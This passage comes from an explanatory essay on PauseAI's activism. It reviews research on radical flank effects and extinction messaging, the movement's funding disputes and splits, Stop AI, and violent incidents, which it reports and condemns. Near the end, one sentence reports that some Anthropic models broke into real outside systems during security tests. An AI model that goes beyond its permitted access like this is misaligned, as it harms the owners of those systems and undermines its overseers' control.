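Jacobine replied to Colbourn that surveys of AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at around 10% and human-level AI decades away. Jacobine argued that if PauseAI warned about current models and they turned out to be harmless, people would be less likely to listen when the real danger arrived. Colbourn answered that no other industry could impose even a 1% risk of killing everyone, and that he was happy to accept any damage to his reputation if humanity survived. But Jacobine was worried about damage that other people in the field would share.

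A Forum user raised a similar concern in 2023. The best answer seems to be a commenter's reply that even if the most dangerous AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would look back on the warnings as silly. AI has advanced quickly since 2023, which makes it hard to mock the activists for overrating the technology. They could still lose credibility if they predict a catastrophe by a certain date and it doesn't happen.

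### The radical flank effect

Social scientists have studied guilt by association as the "radical flank effect", meaning how a movement's more radical groups help or hurt support for its moderate ones. Elmore expected the effect to be positive in AI.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied, and then all read the same description of a moderate group. In the second experiment, on climate change, the first group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group was 69.3 on a 100-point scale among people who read about the peaceful marches,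 and 73.2 among those who read about the stones and bottles. The first experiment, on animal rights, found a similar increase. Both increases were small, at about 0.14 of a standard deviation.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group using them about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues warned that their method may favour a positive result, because reading about two groups in quick succession makes the contrast between them stand out.

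Social Change Lab, a British research group, looked for the effect in a real campaign. In November 2022, the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing on the gantries above it. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people for the researchers just before the protests and 1,415 of them again just afterwards. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The finding appeared in a scientific journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

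The survey had no comparison group of people who missed the protests, and the UN climate conference COP27 began during the same two weeks. Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* acknowledges that COP27 could explain the overall increase in support. The Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for disruptive protests, presents a rise from 50.4% to 53.7% as evidence of a radical flank effect in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). It describes the figures as support for Friends of the Earth, but Social Change Lab gave them for support for the group's goals. The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth is better evidence, because awareness had no such link with support for climate policies, which COP27 should also have boosted.

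Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, though the difference could easily be chance. There were also weak signs of polarisation, with people who already disliked moderate climate groups becoming more opposed to climate policies and sympathisers becoming more supportive. A radical flank might therefore help an AI lobbyist while making the laws she wants more divisive.

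### When disruption backfires

Other researchers have found more harm. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, by far the largest of these studies. Each group read about either a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions caused larger drops. The researchers found no sign that extreme protests helped a more moderate group.

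*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an early version of Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The Activist's Dilemma*, gives a reason for such results. In three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, people supported a movement's cause less when its members used extreme tactics, because they identified less with the movement. The researchers counted inflammatory rhetoric as extreme, along with blocking traffic and damaging property, so activists can put people off without breaking the law.

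Two studies by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, found that blockades and spray paint made people dislike the activists, but found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Joly likewise found that people disliked obstructive climate protests without becoming significantly less supportive of the protesters' goals.

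Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a trial using real newspaper coverage. In the trial, 2,573 people each read one of 100 British articles about disruptive protests, and 649 others read none. Support for environmental policies was 3% higher among the readers, but the share who called themselves environmentalists was 5% lower. So neither the harm in the French experiment nor the benefit that Simpson and colleagues found is a general rule.

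### Is AI like climate change?

Most of these experiments concern tactics that PauseAI doesn't use. Its protesters make a large demand at a peaceful rally, a combination that Simpson and colleagues tested. Some participants read about peaceful marchers who demanded an end to all fossil fuels within a year. Their support for the moderate group was 70.2, compared with 68.4 when the marchers wanted a 15-year phase-out. Across the whole experiment, making the demand more radical had no significant effect on support for the moderates. If AI is similar, a peaceful protest for a pause would do little harm to people asking for milder rules. It would also do little to make them look moderate, which was one of the benefits Elmore hoped for.

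*Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* suggests, however, that the effect may work best in large movements where people can easily tell the factions apart. After the motorway protests, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth was a familiar alternative. Elmore's protests attracted a few dozen people, and few voters could name a moderate AI safety group to compare them with. On a new issue, some people may base their whole idea of the movement on the first protesters they see.

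These studies measured public opinion, but Elmore's critics were most worried about the reactions of a small number of officials and executives who already knew the field. A survey of voters can't show whether a congressional aide would ignore the protesters or remember one embarrassing chant for years.

Michael Dickens, who was planning to donate to PauseAI, wrote in Eevee's thread that he had doubts, including that the evidence for protests was weak and that some peaceful protests might backfire. In June 2025, after reviewing the best studies he could find, he wrote that he had become more confident that peaceful protests work and that PauseAI's tactics resembled the ones in those studies. His review gives some reason to expect some public benefit from PauseAI's rallies, but it doesn't show whether they make lobbyists' meetings go worse.

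### Messages about extinction

Researchers have tested the effects of warnings about AI more directly than the effects of protests. Some people who work on present-day problems such as biased algorithms have argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from those problems. If so, campaigners could also harm other people's policy work in this way. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout.

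Concern doesn't necessarily lead to action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder, gives the results as an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The founder concluded that campaigners should start with harms close to people's lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, recommends the same.

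The trial weakens Elmore's case that protests would help the insiders, because politicians have little reason to fear voters who are worried but won't act. It didn't test whether talking about extinction damages anyone's standing with officials. Campaigners could get more people to act by talking about data centres or jobs instead, but they would then have to make sure those people understood what they were supporting, which is where Elmore's Pentagon protest went wrong.

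## What became of PauseAI, and did the predicted harm appear?

Elmore registered PauseAI US as a non-profit in California on 24 January 2024, less than three weeks before the protest about OpenAI and the Pentagon. PauseAI lists it as a separate legal entity from the international PauseAI Global, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The two groups make the same demand but have different leaders and raise their own money.

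PauseAI US has stayed small. It had three staff in November 2024, when it appealed for donations on the EA Forum (PauseAI US, 2024). One of them, Felix De Simone, had moved to Washington that August to lobby Congress. He reported in the comments that he had spoken to 16 congressional offices, from both parties, and planned to reach more than 50 others within six months. He said many had never heard of the risk that people might lose control of AI. He found them more receptive to this concern than one might expect, and "occasionally" even to a pause. In April 2026 the group held a conference in Washington, PauseCon, where supporters trained to lobby, met with congressional offices and protested at the Capitol.

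PauseAI Global grew through national chapters. PauseAI UK ran the first PauseCon in London in June 2025 for about 60 volunteers, and about 80 people from 15 countries attended another in Brussels in February 2026. In December 2025 Meindertsma moved to the board, and Maxime Fournes, who had worked in deep learning for about ten years, took over as chief executive. By mid-2026 the organisation had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. PauseAI said its total budget since 2023 was less than $600,000.

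### The people who wanted to break the law

Elmore's side of the movement split early over tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, wanted to use civil disobedience, and they founded Stop AI in 2024. "I kicked them out," Elmore told *Fortune* (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). She had already complained on the EA Forum that they had more or less stolen PauseAI's name.

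Stop AI later did much of what critics had feared from PauseAI. Police arrested Reichstadter, who also staged a hunger strike outside Anthropic, over his protests at OpenAI. In November 2025, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader after renouncing nonviolence. Callers told police that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Stop AI denounced him and warned the authorities and AI companies. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

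Elmore had therefore enforced a limit of her own, but not everybody could tell the groups apart. One regular reader of the EA Forum commented there blaming PauseAI for protesters who had interrupted a talk with the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and called him a murderer. The commenter withdrew the charge after a friend explained that the protesters were from Stop AI. A busy official could easily make the same mistake.

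### Money

PauseAI US appealed for donations in 2024 because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a large funder of AI safety work, had given it nothing in the fund's main round. PauseAI US had money only until the end of the year and wanted $150,000 to keep operating until the middle of 2025. One donor gave $90,000.

Another reader asked what the funders had said, because one funder's refusal might be a reason for others to refuse. The unilateralist's curse can apply to donors too, since one optimistic backer can keep a project funded. The reader added that relying too much on a few grantmakers could mean missing good projects. Some commenters suspected a conflict of interest because SFF's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. Another commenter replied that Tallinn generally doesn't vote on the grants.

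Elmore had a longer-running grievance with Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she wrote that it would not fund the group "for political reasons". A year later she accused it of serving Anthropic's interests. These are her accounts of Open Philanthropy's motives, and it could also have turned her down because it expected protests to fail. By the time she made the second accusation, she counted SFF and the Future of Life Institute among her many funders. She projected a budget of $440,000 and hoped to raise $1 million.

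PauseAI Global was in more financial danger. In mid-2026 it announced that its money would run out in October and that it needed $300,000 a year to survive. Its staff soon reported a donation that would fund it for another two months, until about December. If the money ran out, they planned to rely on volunteers again. A director of PauseAI Australia said his chapter would keep going either way.

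### Elmore leaves effective altruism

In 2022 Elmore was still defending effective altruism (EA). In June she suggested that people involved in political campaigns might stay out of the community's discussions about itself. After the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major EA donor, she asked effective altruists not to tear down their own institutions.

By June 2025 Elmore was writing that EA had a "serious courage problem". She said she saw fear in people's eyes when they considered opposing AI companies, and she thought many cared more about their place in a technological elite than about what happened to the world. She wrote that the influential people in the Bay Area and Washington were the ones letting her down. Denkenberger replied that her quarrel was with the minority who wanted to speed up AI, not with the whole community. Chris Leong agreed that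 many people in AI governance lacked courage, but thought that shouting at them without offering a realistic path would mostly cause strife.

Around the end of 2025 Elmore told the Forum that she no longer considered herself an effective altruist. She had lost a job and a community she loved by pursuing a pause, and she no longer thought it worth her time to persuade that community's members. She complained that effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss a pause. Her objection to that reasoning is fair, since a small crowd is weak evidence about whether a policy is good. But although many effective altruists stayed away, so did nearly everyone else, and most of the San Francisco crowd in October 2023 seem to have come from EA and neighbouring circles.

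The replies showed that her tone could lose her potential supporters. A commenter named Tristan said she was pushing away people who were sympathetic but undecided. Elmore accused him of threatening to stop caring about the problem because she had made him uncomfortable. Another commenter pointed out that Tristan had worked with De Simone on a project defending grassroots lobbying of Congress. Someone else thought Elmore's antagonism was useful because it attracted people who were tired of EA's professional manners.

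### PauseAI disowns PauseAI US

PauseAI Global's 2026 appeal mentioned PauseAI US only as a separate organisation with a different approach. Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety, objected in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that nobody could judge one organisation without considering the other. He said that Elmore had made unwarranted personal attacks on him and others, and that both organisations had refused his requests to oppose the attacks.

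An employee of PauseAI US replied that its top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts. He also defended Elmore's view that working for an AI company is wrong. Kasten then gave examples, saying Elmore had repeatedly attacked him online for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, and had compared him to a supporter of slavery. He said she had also attacked people at ARI, a group he considered among AI safety's best advocates in Congress, and that such attacks made it hard for others to work with PauseAI. PauseAI Global's staff promised a fuller answer when Fournes returned from leave.

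Around the start of September, PauseAI Global sent its supporters an email that "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The organisation said attacks on people's character were incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. Several commenters on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* found this reasoning absurd, since people's actions are good evidence of their character. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on extinction from AI, didn't endorse every argument in the email, but wrote that in PauseAI Global's position he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the organisation's name to do it.

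Commenters also discussed Elmore's call for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company employees, including safety researchers. One argued that these researchers might otherwise write papers for PauseAI to show politicians, but were unlikely to help people who wanted to put them on trial. Another supported prosecutions and thought it silly to call a criminal trial violence. A reader of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* objected to pressing individuals to quit, arguing that resignations could only slow AI development because plenty of people who see no danger in it would carry on.

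The thread contains some of the clearest evidence of harm to others. One person had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because Elmore's approach seemed to be the whole movement's. Another had disliked PauseAI for perhaps a year because of the American group's actions. A third said that large funders and their political allies had become very angry with PauseAI, in large part because of PauseAI US. This last account is second-hand, and the same commenter said SFF had blocked funding for all advocacy, which would have hurt PauseAI Global anyway. But the first two people were describing their own reactions, and they had held one organisation responsible for the other, as Elmore's critics had warned people would. The harm fell on fellow campaigners for a pause, however, rather than on lobbyists asking for milder rules.

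Elmore's defenders also credited her with a benefit. One said that seeing her judge people so harshly made him freer to do so himself. When another asked for evidence that this shifts the Overton window, he could offer only his own observation.

### Marches, a hunger strike and a firebomb

The protests of 2026 were larger than Elmore's first ones, and PauseAI was no longer the only organiser. In February, PauseAI and groups concerned with AI's present-day harms led a march in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI counted 300 people and called it the largest AI safety protest so far. According to PauseAI (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support a pause in principle, and the marchers wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to say the same. Transformer doubted that such hedged demands could rally many people for now.

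PauseAI also wrote that marchers worried about present-day harms had come to support a pause "of their own accord" at an assembly after the march. An attendee disputed this, saying that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand and that, as far as he could tell, nobody changed their mind. He also noticed that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction.

In March, Stop AI took part in a separate San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in the city in late November and was on his tenth day on 2 December. Humans in Control (2026), which Vael Gates founded in January, instead wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American election. Several outside groups existed three years after Elmore started with hardly any to join.

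On 10 April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. He had posted on PauseAI's public chat server, and in one message from December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. He had also joined Stop AI's forum, where he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting after being told that it would.

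Elmore was travelling to Washington for the Capitol protest when the attack happened, and faced questions about it when she landed. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, told Goldman that Elmore never advocated violence but was "raising the stakes about doom", and that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against lumping peaceful campaigners with people who want to destroy technology. He thought that ignoring their concerns could cause resentment.

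The attack gave the industry's defenders an easy way to discredit the movement, and PauseAI could not have prevented that by behaving well. But Weiss-Blatt's argument applies to anyone who says publicly that AI may soon kill everyone. She also blamed Yudkowsky, who made his case mainly in writing, so a ban on protests would not have removed this risk.

### Did anyone stop listening?

One episode is evidence against critics' 2023 prediction that companies would shut out safety researchers if activists annoyed them. Google DeepMind had not let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter of protest signed by more than 60 British politicians. A couple of months later, according to PauseAI, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have intended to do so anyway, but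 public criticism evidently didn't make it shut the institute out.

Politicians have been willing to deal with PauseAI too. By its own count, eight members of the European Parliament attended its conference at the Parliament in February 2026, and its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Politicians who thought its members were cranks would have stayed away. It would be more telling if a lobbyist for milder rules had lost a meeting because of a protest. Kasten had every reason to mention such a case if he knew of one, but he complained instead about Elmore's attacks on colleagues.

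Fournes's organisation acknowledged that some well-known figures, such as Yoshua Bengio, avoid associating with it to protect their position in the middle. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought PauseAI had a poor reputation, citing the fact that far more people had signed a Future of Life Institute statement on superintelligence than a similar one from PauseAI. PauseAI answered that the institute had spent $17 million in 2024 and could reach many more people. Bengio's caution suggests that associating with PauseAI can damage an insider's reputation, but also that a careful insider can avoid that damage.

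There is just as little evidence that public pressure helped. PauseAI reports that the Green politician Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position at the Brussels conference but said she needed more public support. A politician's aide told an Australian volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. Both stories support Elmore's belief that politicians want to hear from voters before they act, but they also suggest that PauseAI had not yet mobilized enough voters in those places to influence politicians.

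The worry that a broad coalition would lose its focus on extinction has partly come true. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. His chapter tries to bring every conversation with politicians back to extinction. PauseAI Global has run a campaign about jobs to introduce people to the subject, which makes it harder to know what its supporters support.

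### Public opinion and the other causes

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 essay, cites polls from 2023 and 2024 in which 77% of Americans had little or no trust in businesses and government to use AI responsibly. People can distrust AI's developers without supporting a pause, and the polls are too old to show whether Republicans and Democrats have since moved apart on the issue. The essay also reports that, when its author last checked, only a little over 1,000 people had pledged to join a planned march on Washington against superintelligence.

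Government action has not followed simple party lines either. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Lawfare, although one of PauseAI's critics had expected the administration to be hostile to warnings of doom. The commenter from CeSIA pointed out that this happened without any visible public campaign. PauseAI Global conceded that governments sometimes act without one, but argued that when a president acts overnight without public backing, the next can reverse the decision just as quickly.

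Many other things changed the debate in these years. Models became far more capable, and in the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic also fought publicly with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical to AI, and the industry lobbied hard throughout. PauseAI Global had spent less in three years than the Future of Life Institute spent in two weeks of 2024, so any good or harm it did was probably too small to see in national politics alongside these other influences.

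Even PauseAI Global knew little about its own reach. Until its first coordinated email campaign in 2026, it could not track how many people took part.
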